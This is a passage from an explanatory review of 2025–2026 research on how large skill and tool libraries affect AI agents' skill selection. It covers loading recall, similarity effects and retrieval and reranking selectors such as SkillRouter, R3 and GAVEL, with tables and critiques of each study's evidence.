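| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

Adding 100 irrelevant skills barely changed task success, but adding 1,000 lowered it by 13 points. The same models solved about 29% of the tasks with no skills, so the 1,000 irrelevant skills removed more than half of the benefit of the golden skills.

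As the library grew, the agents loaded fewer skills and seldom loaded other skills in place of the ones they missed. The average number loaded per run fell from 1.72 to 0.66, measured on a slightly larger set of 86 tasks. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the agents loaded a skill that was not golden in 7.2% of runs. In 3.8% of runs, they loaded one that closely resembled a golden skill they had missed, such as `excel` instead of `xlsx`. These substitutions were far too rare to explain the fall in recall.

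Recall fell even on tasks with one golden skill, from 91.9% to 38.0%, so tasks that need several skills do not explain the decline either. On tasks with four or more golden skills, recall fell from 58.8% to 14.8%.

Liu and colleagues also ran a smaller check on three proprietary models, using 37 of the tasks. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, recall fell from 81.3% to 30.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 77.4% to 43.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 76.2% to 49.3% for GPT-5.4. Claude had the steepest fall in recall but the smallest drop in task success, from 64.9% to 62.2%. Newer versions of all six models have since come out, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

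### Choosing skills as a separate step

The same models do much better when they only have to choose skills. Liu and colleagues gave each model the task and the full list of skills and asked it to name up to five that were likely to be useful.

| Irrelevant skills added | Golden skills named when only choosing | Golden skills loaded when doing the task | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4% | 73.6% | 24.8 |
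| 10 | 91.5% | 68.2% | 23.3 |
| 100 | 88.7% | 53.3% | 35.4 |
| 1,000 | 73.9% | 27.4% | 46.5 |

GLM-5 had the widest gap between choosing the right skills and loading them. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, it chose 82.5% of the golden skills when it only had to choose, but loaded 20.9% of them when it had to do the task. Kimi K2.5 chose 80.7% and loaded 40.5%, and MiniMax M2.5 chose 58.4% and loaded 21.5%.

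Liu and colleagues conclude that models can still recognise the right skills in a large library but lose track of them while working. The table only partly supports this, because the models also got worse at choosing skills when that was their only task. Their recall on that task fell by 24.5 points, about half of the 46-point fall in loading. The other half comes from the widening gap between the skills they could name and the skills they loaded.

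There was also a gap of about 25 points before anyone added an irrelevant skill, so library size cannot be its only cause. A model can name a skill without using up a step, but an agent working on a task has to spend a step loading it and may decide, sometimes correctly, that it doesn't need the skill.

### Masking descriptions and planning first

To find out why agents stopped loading the right skill, Liu and colleagues took ten of the tasks, installed 1,000 irrelevant skills with each, and tried two changes. In the first, they masked the irrelevant skills by replacing their names, descriptions and file locations with placeholders of about the same length. In the second, they left the list unchanged but told the agent to consider which skills it needed before starting work.

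| Condition | Golden skills loaded | Runs that loaded no skill | Runs that loaded every golden skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No irrelevant skills | 73.5% | 5.6% | 52.2% |
| 1,000 irrelevant skills | 18.6% | 62.2% | 6.7% |
| 1,000, all masked | 63.9% | 23.6% | 49.4% |
| 1,000, agent told to plan first | 44.6% | 15.7% | 25.8% |

Masking restored most of the loading even though the list stayed about as long, so length cannot be the main problem. The content of the irrelevant entries must matter. But masking also made the golden skills very easy to find, because they were the only readable entries left. The test therefore does not show whether the other descriptions had been distracting the model or had simply made the choice harder.

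They then masked one field at a time, with a single attempt per task and model, or 30 runs in each condition.

| What the masking hid in the irrelevant skills | Golden skills loaded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.3% |
| Names | 43.7% |
| File locations | 47.5% |
| Names and file locations | 51.7% |
| Descriptions | 63.3% |

Hiding the descriptions helped most. An agent needs a skill's name or location to load it directly, so hiding both should make irrelevant skills harder to choose. But recall was about 12 points lower with names and locations hidden than with only descriptions hidden, which suggests that descriptions interfere even when the agent can't load the skills directly. Descriptions are not the whole problem, though, because hiding the names alone brought more than half of the improvement. With 30 runs per condition, the smaller differences could be chance.

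Telling the agent to plan first more than doubled recall, but recall was still well below its level when no irrelevant skills were present. Part of the loss occurred because the plans omitted golden skills. The agents' first responses named 39.9% of the golden skills, whereas the same models named 70.6% on the same ten tasks when they only had to choose skills. The two prompts contained nearly the same task text and skill list, but the agents' prompt also asked them to begin the task.

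Agents also sometimes skipped skills they had planned to load, or left relevant skills out of their plans. GLM-5 failed a task about adaptive cruise control after planning to load `pid-controller`, `vehicle-dynamics` and `simulation-metrics` but opening only the first. MiniMax M2.5 failed a charting task after writing a step-by-step plan that used D3, a JavaScript library, but did not mention the installed skill `d3-visualization`.

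### Two proposed causes

Liu and colleagues propose two causes. The first, which they call semantic interference, is that irrelevant descriptions look like plausible next steps, so the relevant one is less likely to stand out. The second, instruction interference, is that the model chooses skills less well when it has to work on the task in the same response.

They link the two by suggesting that a description plays a different role in each setting. For an agent doing a task, "Use when the user asks for minutes" is a conditional instruction to keep in mind throughout, and a library of 1,000 skills adds 1,000 of these. A model that only has to choose a skill just compares that sentence with the request.

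The experiments show that the content of irrelevant entries affects loading, and that models choose worse when they also have to start the task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the two-role explanation is an interpretation, because they observed what the models did but did not examine their internal workings.

Differences between the prompts may explain part of the effect more simply. The choosing prompt asks only for a short list of names. The working prompt requires the agent to write commands in a strict format, and a response that uses the built-in loading command can contain nothing else. To load three skills, an agent may therefore have to delay the task three times. If this discourages loading, letting an agent load several skills at once might reduce the number it fails to load, but Liu and colleagues did not test that.

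### Narrowing the list first

A more direct remedy is preselection, which cuts the list to a few candidates before the agent begins. Liu and colleagues compared three methods, each of which passed on at most five skills:

- In full-list selection, a model reads all the names and descriptions and picks from them.
- Similarity search turns the task and each skill's description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the five closest matches.
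- The hybrid method has a model write several short search queries for different parts of the task, runs a similarity search for each, and lets a model choose from the combined results.

The agent then saw only the selected skills and still had to decide whether to open them.

| Irrelevant skills | Method | Golden skills loaded | Tasks solved | Tokens per run | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
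| 10 | None | 68.2% | 54.3% | 494,000 | None |
| 10 | Full list | 73.6% | 52.4% | 509,000 | 8 s |
| 10 | Similarity search | 70.1% | 48.0% | 494,000 | Not measured |
| 10 | Hybrid | 72.9% | 53.7% | 519,000 | 33 s |
| 100 | None | 53.3% | 49.4% | 632,000 | None |
| 100 | Full list | 73.0% | 54.9% | 508,000 | 9.5 s |
| 100 | Similarity search | 69.3% | 49.6% | 506,000 | Not measured |
| 100 | Hybrid | 70.5% | 50.0% | 497,000 | 37 s |
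| 1,000 | None | 27.4% | 38.6% | 1,966,000 | None |
| 1,000 | Full list | 62.0% | 51.6% | 547,000 | 19 s |
| 1,000 | Similarity search | 58.6% | 46.5% | 503,000 | Not measured |
| 1,000 | Hybrid | 67.1% | 52.8% | 554,000 | 41 s |
| 10,000 | Similarity search | 48.5% | 41.5% | 469,000 | Not measured |
| 10,000 | Hybrid | 55.2% | 50.4% | 547,000 | Not measured |

With ten irrelevant skills, preselection raised recall slightly but did not help agents solve more tasks. With 100, full-list selection gave the best results. With 1,000, full-list selection and the hybrid method solved almost the same number of tasks, differing by 1.2 points, or three of the 246 combinations of task and model. Liu and colleagues considered it infeasible to put 10,000 descriptions in a prompt. At that size, the hybrid method did clearly better than similarity search alone.

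Preselection also saves tokens in a large library. Without it, the agent sends the full list to the model again at each step, which quadruples token use when there are 1,000 irrelevant skills, whereas full-list selection sends the list only once. The 41-second delay matters little in a run of about 15 minutes, but a user waiting for a quick answer would notice it. Liu and colleagues timed the two methods at different periods, so the difference partly reflects how busy the model providers were.

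The hybrid method does better in very large libraries because a single search can match one part of a task and miss the others. With 10,000 irrelevant skills in the library, a single search returning 100 candidates found all the required skills in 78.0% of tasks. Several searches returning 100 candidates in total found them all in 86.2%.

With all three methods, an agent that discovers halfway through a task that it needs a skill left out by preselection cannot easily recover it. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, the hybrid shortlist contained an average of 1.97 of the 2.52 golden skills per task, and the full-list shortlist contained 1.78. Liu and colleagues suggest repeating the selection during the task but did not try it, and they did not test models trained specifically to select skills.

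### When the other skills are similar

Liu and colleagues drew their irrelevant skills at random, so most had little to do with the task. Choosing the right skill is harder in a library full of similar ones, even when choosing is the model's only task.

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of research on skill libraries, identifies one experiment as the clearest controlled test of how library size affects skill selection. The experiment used 200 invented skills from eight domains, such as mathematics, coding and translation. It tested two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Their only task was to read a request and a list of skills, then reply with the identifier of exactly one skill.

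Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. The experiment's formula for this decline is:

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ) − εI

N is the number of skills, and α is the accuracy with a small library. κ is the library size at which the first part of the formula falls to half of α, and γ sets how steeply it falls. I measures how similar the skills are to one another, and ε is how strongly that similarity affects the model. The first part alone fits the measurements well, with κ at 92 skills and γ at 1.72 for GPT-4o mini, and κ at 84 skills and γ at 1.56 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o mini, with α at about 0.97, it gives 90% accuracy with 20 skills, 72% with 50 and 20% with 200.

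On the fitted curve for GPT-4o mini, the library has to grow about thirteenfold for accuracy to fall from 90% to 10% of its starting level. Because the decline is so gradual, the formula gives no particular size below which a library is safe. The experiment's write-up calls the decline a phase transition and compares it to the limits of human working memory, but this suggests a much sharper drop than the curve shows.

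It is also hard to tell from this curve how much of the decline comes from size, because larger libraries contained more skills of the same kind. The 200 skills belonged to 40 categories of five skills each. A second test separated library size from similarity between skills. It started with clearly different skills and added one or two competitors for each, with a similar description but a different function, such as `compute_average` beside `calculate_sum`.

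With 20 different skills and no competitors (similar skills that could be chosen by mistake), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini always chose the right skill. Adding one competitor per skill lowered accuracy by 7 to 30 percentage points, and adding two lowered it by 17 to 63. These additions also increased the total number of skills, but accuracy still fell by 18 to 30 points when the total stayed at 20 and pairs of similar skills replaced the different ones. GPT-4o handled competitors better than GPT-4o mini. With ten original skills and two competitors for each, GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o mini 37%.

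A third test added each skill's instructions to the list, at lengths of about 30, 100 or 300 tokens. This made no clear difference to accuracy, which fits the masking result: longer text does little harm if it does not make the skills harder to tell apart.

The same experiment tested hierarchical selection, in which the model first picks a group of skills and then one skill from that group. In libraries of 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from about 45% to between 83% and 85%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. The improvement is hard to interpret because each group contained three near-synonyms, such as "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", and only one counted as correct, although any of the three would have satisfied a user who wanted a total. The groups were also very tidy, whereas in a real library somebody has to create them, and a model that picks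 the wrong group will not see the right skill.

Newer models are also sensitive to similarity. Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, tested models that could search a library and read whole skill files before choosing. They measured the choices with F1, a score that counts both missed golden skills and wrongly chosen ones, where 1 is perfect. With 50 other skills in the library each time, they varied how similar those skills were to the right ones:

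| Model | F1 with unrelated skills | F1 with very similar skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.70 | 0.46 |

In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues grew the library until F1 had dropped by 0.10 and did not recover. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached that point with about 27 other skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 46, GPT-5.5 with 56 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 195. With 50,000 other skills, Claude still chose at least one golden skill in 60% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 40%. All the reported rates at that size are multiples of 10%, which suggests that few cases were tested, so the order of the models is more reliable than the exact figures.

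Agents can have trouble with even a very short list if the skills are similar enough. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu and colleagues added similar skills to bring the list up to five. The share of runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 loaded every golden skill fell from 49% to 31%. Limiting the number of installed skills would not have prevented this drop.

### Growth to 202 skills

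In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) tested a library of a more ordinary size. They started with the SkillsBench tasks and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They kept a task for a model only if each of the task's golden skills raised the success rate by at least four points, which left 38 task-model pairs. They then expanded the library from the golden skills alone to 52, 102 and finally all 202 skills written for the benchmark's tasks.

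The success rate fell by 8 points with 52 skills in the library, 14 with 102 and 21 with 202. Song and Wei divide each fall into two parts. Context overhead is the loss that would remain if agents made the same loading choices as before but did worse with the longer list in their context. Skill shadowing is the loss from changes in what agents load, including runs where they load nothing.

The context part for 202 skills can be worked out from their figures. With only the golden skills installed, 88% of runs loaded a golden skill and 12% loaded nothing. With 202 skills, runs that loaded only golden skills succeeded 45% of the time, down from 52%, and runs that loaded nothing succeeded 7% of the time, down from 12%. The context part is therefore:

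0.88 × (0.52 − 0.45) + 0.12 × (0.12 − 0.07) ≈ 0.07

Shadowing accounts for the other 14 of the 21 points. Song and Wei conclude that selection failures are the main bottleneck, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval is 6 to 26 points for shadowing and −13 to 25 points for context overhead. The data therefore show that changes in selection do harm, but they do not rule out that the longer context does as much harm.

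*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, adds that Song and Wei kept only cases in which the skills helped, so the 21 points don't estimate what usually happens when a library grows. Failing to load a skill does little harm when the skill would have made little difference to the task.

The two models failed in different ways:

| Model and library | Loaded only golden skills | Loaded at least one other skill | Loaded nothing |
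|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, golden skills only | 80.9% | 0% | 19.1% |
| Haiku 4.5, 202 skills | 29.3% | 4.8% | 65.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6, golden skills only | 97.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6, 202 skills | 81.4% | 14.0% | 4.5% |

Haiku mostly stopped using skills, as the open models did in *Lost in Implicit Routing*. Sonnet kept using them but loaded a wrong one more often. The evidence for shadowing comes mainly from Haiku, where shadowing accounts for an estimated 17 of the 26 points lost. For Sonnet, the estimate is 4 of 15 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few runs.

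The wrong choices were often understandable. One task asks the agent to count coins in a Mario video, and its golden skills are `ffmpeg`, `image_editing` and `object_counter`. Agents often loaded `video-frame-extraction` first, which belonged to other tasks but had a description that fitted this one well. In another task, agents loaded the general-sounding `senior-data-scientist` instead of four specialised data analysis skills. Song and Wei's counts of these cases are inconsistent, so they are better evidence of which skills agents confuse than of how often they confuse them.

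### Why some agents load nothing and others load the wrong skill

These studies disagree partly because they used different kinds of tests. In the experiment with invented skills, the models had to name exactly one skill, so every error was a wrong choice. An agent doing a real task can also carry on without loading a skill, and the studies that allowed this found many cases where the agent failed to load a skill it should have used.

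How similar the skills are also matters. A random skill from a public market is seldom a plausible alternative, so when agents stop loading the right skill, they usually load nothing. Han and colleagues also found this in Skill-Use when they installed the right skill in Claude Code with 9, 19 or 29 random others. Most of the drop in correct loading appeared with ten skills in the library, and nearly all of it came from runs in which the agent opened no skill. Wrong choices stayed below a few percent and mostly involved skills with broad descriptions, such as `test-driven-development` and `software-architecture`. Song and Wei's library contained more plausible alternatives because all its skills came from the same benchmark and several of its tasks involve similar work.

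But similarity cannot explain why Haiku and Sonnet behaved so differently with the same 202 skills. Sonnet loaded a skill in almost every run with both small and large libraries, so most of its errors must have been wrong choices. Haiku loaded no skill in 19% of runs with only the golden skills installed, and a larger library made this much more common. Song and Wei selected tasks separately for each model, so the tasks were not identical, but a difference this large probably comes mainly from the models.

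## Choosing a shortlist before the agent starts work

The shortlists described so far came from general-purpose models not trained to pick skills. In 2026 several groups built dedicated skill selectors and tested them on libraries of up to about 80,000 skills. Anthropic and OpenAI have also added a tool search step to their platforms.

### Retrieval and reranking

Most selectors work in two stages. Retrieval quickly cuts the library to perhaps 20 candidates, and reranking then compares those candidates with the request more carefully.

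Retrieval normally uses the similarity search described earlier. An embedding model computes each skill's list of numbers, called a vector, once and in advance, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a request arrives, the model computes its vector too, and the system compares the two directions using cosine similarity:

cos(q, s) = (q · s) / (|q| × |s|)

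Here q is the request's vector and s is the skill's. The dot product q · s is the product of the vectors' first numbers, plus the product of their second numbers, and so on. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of q's numbers. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. Suppose the request to write up the board call from its transcript becomes (3, 4), and the library holds three skills:

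| Skill | Vector | Cosine similarity | Reranker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `call-transcriber` | (5, 12) | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| `meeting-minutes` | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| `press-summary` | (12, 5) | 0.86 | Not scored |

For `meeting-minutes`, the calculation is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. The transcription skill scores slightly higher because the request mentions both a call and a transcript. If retrieval sends the top two to the reranker, the reranker can correct the order. It reads the request and one candidate's text together, so it can take into account that the transcript already exists. The embedding model can't do this because it computed the skill's vector before the request arrived.

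If retrieval passes on only its top candidate, it drops `meeting-minutes`, and neither the reranker nor the agent can choose it. *The Router Within* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit on SRA-Bench, which has a library of 26,262 skills. The best retriever included a golden skill in its top 20 for 96.8% of tasks, and the worst did so for 62.3%. Even a perfect reranker would therefore have no golden skill to choose for more than a third of the tasks if it used the worst retriever's top 20.

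Reranking the whole library would avoid the problem but use far too many tokens. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Skill Is Not Document* that scoring all 10,246 skills in their collection against one request could take 47.2 million tokens, compared with at most 92,160 for scoring 20.

### Training a selector on skill files

*SkillRouter*, a system from Alibaba first published in March 2026, uses two small Qwen3 models, a retriever and a reranker, each with 0.6 billion parameters. Both read a skill's name, its description and the start of its instructions, up to 2,500 characters for the retriever and 2,000 for the reranker.

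Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the retriever in *SkillRouter* on 37,979 realistic requests. GPT-4o mini wrote each request from one public skill without naming it. The retriever learned to match each request to the skill it was based on rather than to ten others. Four of these were similar in meaning, three were similar in wording, two came from the same category and one was random.

Public collections contain many near-copies, so some of the ten "wrong" skills would have done the job. The researchers removed about 10% of these "wrong" skills because they had the same name as the right skill, or almost the same text or vector. That raised the retriever's accuracy by 4 points.

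Without a reranker, a golden skill ranked first for 65.3% of tasks. This rose to 74.0% with a reranker trained to find the best candidate in a list of 20, but fell to 43.3% with one trained to judge each candidate in the list separately.

The test used 75 SkillsBench tasks with two pools of skills, and scores are averages over the two. One pool had 78,361 skills, and the harder one added 780 that looked relevant but did something else. A pair of general-purpose Qwen3 models with about 13 times as many parameters scored 68.0%, six points below SkillRouter, which is a difference of only four or five tasks. On a second test with 256 requests, SkillRouter led by only one request. The safer conclusion is that a small selector trained for the task can match a much larger general-purpose one.

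Zheng and colleagues also gave the selected skills to four agents running in Claude Code. The agents completed 14.9% of the tasks with no skills and 32.7% with the golden skills. They completed 27.6% with SkillRouter's top-ranked skill and 25.8% with the larger pair's. That 1.8-point difference is about 16 runs out of 900, and the researchers did not test whether it was statistically significant.

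SkillRouter did worst on tasks that need several skills. Its top ten results included all the golden skills for 35.3% of these tasks, compared with 38.2% for the larger pair.

### Choosing skills that work together

A selector that ranks each skill separately can produce a poor shortlist. It may include two code-review skills that both fit the request but duplicate each other, and omit a skill that seems marginal but covers a step the others don't. *Tools Are Not Islands* (2026) makes the same argument about tools.

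R3, which Wang and colleagues at Tencent published in June 2026, trains on rejected skill combinations, which other projects throw away. Researchers often create training requests by giving a model two or three skills and asking for a task that needs them all. Sometimes the model rejects the combination because no natural task would need it. For example, it rejected "Code Review" with "Systematic Code Review" because one of them was enough.

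The researchers started with 95,212 public skills, removed duplicates and simple file-handling skills, and kept 10,246. They drew each combination from skills on related topics, because random combinations would be so easy to reject that they would teach little. Even so, the model accepted only 56.3% of pairs and 36.5% of triples. This produced 30,287 training requests and 32,828 rejections.

R3's retriever learns to match a request to all the skills it needs. Its reranker learns from lists of ten candidates, each graded on a three-level scale. The correct ("golden") skills get the highest grade, skills from rejected combinations get the middle one, and all other candidates get the lowest.

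The test has 5,696 requests in English and Chinese and 2,050 skills that were not used in training. A different model drafted the requests, and nine experts checked the labels of the requests that need several skills. The strictest measure, Set-Compat, applies only to these multi-skill requests. If a request needs m skills, those skills must fill the first m places in the ranking.

| System | Golden skill ranked first | Set-Compat |
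|---|---|---|
| General Qwen3 retriever, 8 billion parameters | 62.3% | 10.7% |
| R3's retriever | 72.1% | 28.1% |
| With SkillRouter's reranker added | 68.0% | 24.4% |
| With R3's reranker, trained without rejections | 72.3% | 29.5% |
| With R3's reranker, rejections matched to the wrong requests | 75.1% | 29.7% |
| With R3's reranker, rejections matched correctly | 75.4% | 33.3% |

The rerankers in the last two rows trained on equally difficult candidates, but only one learned which combination was wrong for which request. This raised Set-Compat by 3.6 points but barely improved the choice of the first skill. The percentages are consistent with a total of 505 requests that need several skills, so the gain is 18 more complete sets.

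Training the retriever on the rejections made it worse, lowering Set-Compat from 28.1% to 21.6%. The retriever has only one vector for each skill, but a skill that is unnecessary for one request may be essential for another. The reranker computes a new score for every request, so it avoids this conflict.

R3's reranker still scores each skill separately, so it cannot directly detect that two skills in the same shortlist do the same thing. It can, however, learn that a certain kind of skill is probably unnecessary for a certain request. Two-thirds of the sets of skills remained incomplete or out of order. Wang and colleagues also used only synthetic requests and did not test whether R3 helped agents finish more tasks.

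### Using the agent's own model

SkillRouter and R3 use separate models that are much less capable than the agent. GAVEL, which Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, gets its scores from the agent's own model without changing it.

For each token a language model reads, every layer computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that captures some of the token's meaning in context. GAVEL uses the states from one layer about 70% of the way through the model. Its only trained parts are two matrices, one for the task's states and one for the skills' states, which make the two comparable. Together they have 7.9 million parameters, compared with 32 billion in Qwen3-32B, the main model in the tests. Chen and colleagues trained the matrices on 51,104 model-written requests for 9,084 public skills.

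GAVEL then works as follows:

1. When someone installs a skill, the model reads the whole file once, and GAVEL stores a compressed version of the resulting states.
2. When the agent may need a skill, GAVEL compares each token of the task with the stored states of every skill. Each token adds to the scores of only the few skills it matches best. The result for each skill is its first score, g.
3. For about nine leading candidates, the model reads the skill followed by the task. GAVEL records L, which measures how well the model predicts the task's wording after reading the skill, and V, which measures how strongly it favours "yes" over "no" when asked if the skill provides what the task needs.
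4. GAVEL picks the skill with the highest total, S = g + αL + γV.

For Qwen3-32B, the weights α = 1 and γ = 0.025 put the three scores on a common scale. In the board-call example, L should be higher for `meeting-minutes` than for a video-editing skill, because a request about a transcript should be easier to predict from the text of `meeting-minutes`.

Chen and colleagues ran tests on SRA-Bench, SkillRouter's 75 tasks and SkillRet, which has 4,997 requests and a library of 6,660 skills. Because the labels miss many adequate skills, the researchers scored each choice in two ways. The first score counts only labelled skills. The second also counts an unlabelled skill if GPT-5.6 Sol judged it at least as good as the labelled ones. The researchers checked 200 of these judgments, agreed with 171 and found the model slightly too generous.

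| Selector | SkillRet | SRA-Bench | SkillRouter's tasks, easier pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 84.6% / 94.6% | 82.2% / 87.3% | 69.3% / 94.7% |
| Qwen3 retriever and reranker, 8 billion parameters each | 69.2% / 86.5% | 64.6% / 74.0% | 66.7% / 92.0% |
| Qwen3-32B choosing from 20 names and descriptions | 65.3% / 86.4% | 56.3% / 64.3% | 54.7% / 90.7% |
| Qwen3-32B choosing from 20 full files | 65.1% / 84.2% | 63.5% / 71.3% | 58.7% / 90.7% |

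GAVEL leads on both scores, although on SkillRouter's tasks it beats the next system by only two tasks out of 75. The gap between the two scores is often larger than the gap between systems. In one case GAVEL chose a skill for chemistry software that had exactly the same description as the golden skill, and this counted as an error under the labels.

Selectors trained on one collection can also do badly on another. SkillRouter's retriever ranked a correct skill first for 74.2% of SkillRet's requests but only 24.6% of SRA-Bench's tasks, where plain word matching scored 48.2%. SRA-Bench's library is mostly web pages rather than skill files written for agents. On R3's test, the same retriever scored 22.1%, about half the score of the untrained model it was built from.

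GAVEL's largest advantage came when the need for a skill arose partway through a task. Chen and colleagues built 372 simulated conversations in which a user, a tool's result or the agent's own plan revealed the need, or in which the agent had already loaded a wrong skill. GAVEL beat the next-best system by between 8.6 and 21.9 points, depending on the type of conversation. The other selectors had to work from either the whole conversation, including its irrelevant topics, or only the last message.

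The paper also tests GAVEL in a working agent on Skill-Use, with a small classifier added to decide when to look for a skill. On its own, Qwen3-32B opened a skill in only 2 of the 175 tasks that called for one. With GAVEL, it loaded the right skill in 90.9% of tasks. But an ordinary retriever and reranker reached 89.7%, and forcing the model to pick a skill first reached 83.4%, so most of the improvement came from making the model consult the library at all. The paper reports that GAVEL beat frontier models running in Codex, but it compares GAVEL with only four of them and leaves out GPT-5.5, which did better than GAVEL without such help.

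GAVEL also needs the model's hidden states, which companies do not normally share when they sell access to a model over the internet. Anthropic or OpenAI would have to run GAVEL for an agent built on Claude or GPT.

### Are names and descriptions enough?

The strongest evidence against relying on descriptions comes from SkillRouter's tests. Zheng and colleagues took three untrained systems and withheld the skills' instructions, leaving only names and descriptions:

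| System | With the start of the instructions | Names and descriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen3 retriever | 56.0% | 18.7% |
| Large Qwen3 retriever | 64.0% | 25.3% |
| Large Qwen3 retriever and reranker | 68.0% | 24.0% |

These are drops of 37 to 44 points. Wang and colleagues quote an earlier range of 31 to 44. Missing descriptions cannot explain the drops, because only 0.12% of the skills had none. Short descriptions cannot fully explain them either. The median description was 21 words long, compared with 704 for the instructions, but even for golden skills with descriptions of more than 35 words, withholding the instructions lowered the large retriever's score by 32 points.

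Further tests in the same paper make the case look weaker. When the researchers trained the small retriever on names and descriptions alone, it reached 51.3%, compared with 65.3% for the version trained with instructions. Training cut the gap from 37 points to 14. Much of the original drop came from how badly an untrained retriever handles short descriptions, not only from what the descriptions leave out.

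Better descriptions also helped. GPT-5.4 mini read each golden skill in full and wrote a new description of 40 to 60 words. Using only names and descriptions, three retriever-and-reranker systems, including SkillRouter, improved from scores of 24.0% to 27.3% to scores of 52.7% to 61.3%. With the instructions included, they scored between 64.0% and 74.0%. The test overstates the benefit of the new descriptions because only the golden skills got them. New descriptions can also make some selectors worse. The retriever trained on ordinary descriptions fell from 51.3% to 32.0% with the new ones.

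Duplicate skills in the pool may also exaggerate the drop. If two skills have the same name and description, a selector that sees nothing else has to guess which one the benchmark labels as golden.

Other studies found that names and descriptions worked quite well. In *Semantic Context for Tool Orchestration* (2025), a similarity search over names and descriptions ranked the right tool first 75% of the time among 10,000 distractors. Letting a language model choose from the top five raised this to nearly 90%. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, the models that only had to choose skills also did well from names and descriptions, at least with up to 100 random skills in the list.

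Three differences between the studies probably explain most of the disagreement. SkillRouter had the largest pool, included many skills with overlapping purposes, and used embedding and reranking models rather than general language models to choose among them. Telling random skills apart takes much less detail, and a capable language model can infer more from a short description.

Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their retriever cut the library to 20 skills, then Qwen3-32B chose one using either their descriptions or their full files. Full files raised accuracy by seven points on SRA-Bench, where many skills have uninformative titles. They lowered the more lenient score by two points on SkillRet and made almost no difference on SkillRouter's tasks. When the golden skill's full text was in the prompt on SkillRet, the model still picked another skill 29% of the time.

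For a large public library, then, it makes sense to search the instructions as well as the descriptions. Once the list is down to 20 skills, good descriptions are often enough. Descriptions still matter after the search. In SkillRouter's agent tests, Claude Code showed the agents only the names and descriptions of the selected skills. An agent can ignore a well-chosen skill if its description does not make clear why it fits.

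### Shortlists of tools

A tool has no long file of instructions to search, so tool selectors work mostly from names, descriptions and arguments. RAG-MCP, an early design for MCP servers, searches the servers' descriptions and gives the model only the best match. Gan and Sun (2025) report in *RAG-MCP* that this raised accuracy on web-search tasks from 13.6% to 43.1% and halved the length of the prompt. Keyword filtering reached 18.2%.

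This is weak evidence by current standards. The paper describes 20 trials per method, but no number of successes out of 20 gives 43.13%, so the figure must be an average over something the paper does not explain. In a separate stress test, success was above 90% with fewer than about 30 servers, but most attempts failed with more than about 100. The paper does not make clear whether the retriever or the language model made the choice in that test.

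Overlapping tools cause problems no matter how good the search is, so *ToolScope* (Liu, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) merges them first. It finds pairs of tools with a cosine similarity above 0.82 and asks GPT-4o whether they do the same thing. It then groups the tools that match and writes one new description for each group. Grouping can go wrong when A matches B and B matches C but A and C differ, so GPT-4o checks each group again and splits it if necessary. The system then retrieves and reranks tools from the shorter list.

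| Test (number of tools) | Word matching | Similarity search | ToolScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal-Tools (4,076) | 54.4% | 54.8% | 89.0% |
| BFCL (400) | 85.0% | 88.8% | 93.8% |
| UltraTool (1,885) | 36.6% | 67.3% | 75.2% |

GPT-4o made the final choice in each test, from five tools in the first two and 30 in the third. The paper's headline gain of up to 38.6 points compares ToolScope with word matching on UltraTool, where its gain over similarity search is 7.9 points. ToolScope also has an advantage in the scoring, because the researchers updated the correct answers to match the merged tools, while the other methods could still lose points for picking a duplicate. That may be fair if the duplicates are interchangeable. But the scores cover only the choice of tool, and in a real system somebody would still have to make the merged tool call the right function.

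Anthropic and OpenAI instead let the model search for tools while it works. The developer marks tools as deferred, which keeps their full definitions out of the prompt until the model searches for them. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* says that this typically cuts the tokens spent on definitions by more than 85% and loads three to five tools per request. It also says that Claude's accuracy falls significantly beyond 30 to 50 tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, the catalogue can hold up to 10,000 tools, and each search returns at most five by default. OpenAI offers a version that it runs itself and another in which the developer's software does the search, for example when the available tools depend on the project.

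The reported effects of search on accuracy vary. In *Introducing Advanced Tool Use on the Claude Developer Platform*, Wu (2025) reports that search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% on Anthropic's test. Epsilla (2026) reports a smaller rise, from 79.5% to 88.1%, for the newer Opus 4.5. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers and found that search cut token use by 47% without changing accuracy, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 with native computer use mode*. The tests differ, but the results suggest that stronger models gain less accuracy from search and benefit mainly from the shorter prompt.

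### Delay, cost and skills left out

The designs above were tested on different libraries, so their accuracy figures do not give a single ranking. Their delays are easier to compare, although the hardware also differed:

| Selector | Work for each selection | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| SkillRouter's retriever alone | One pass of a small model | 0.02 s |
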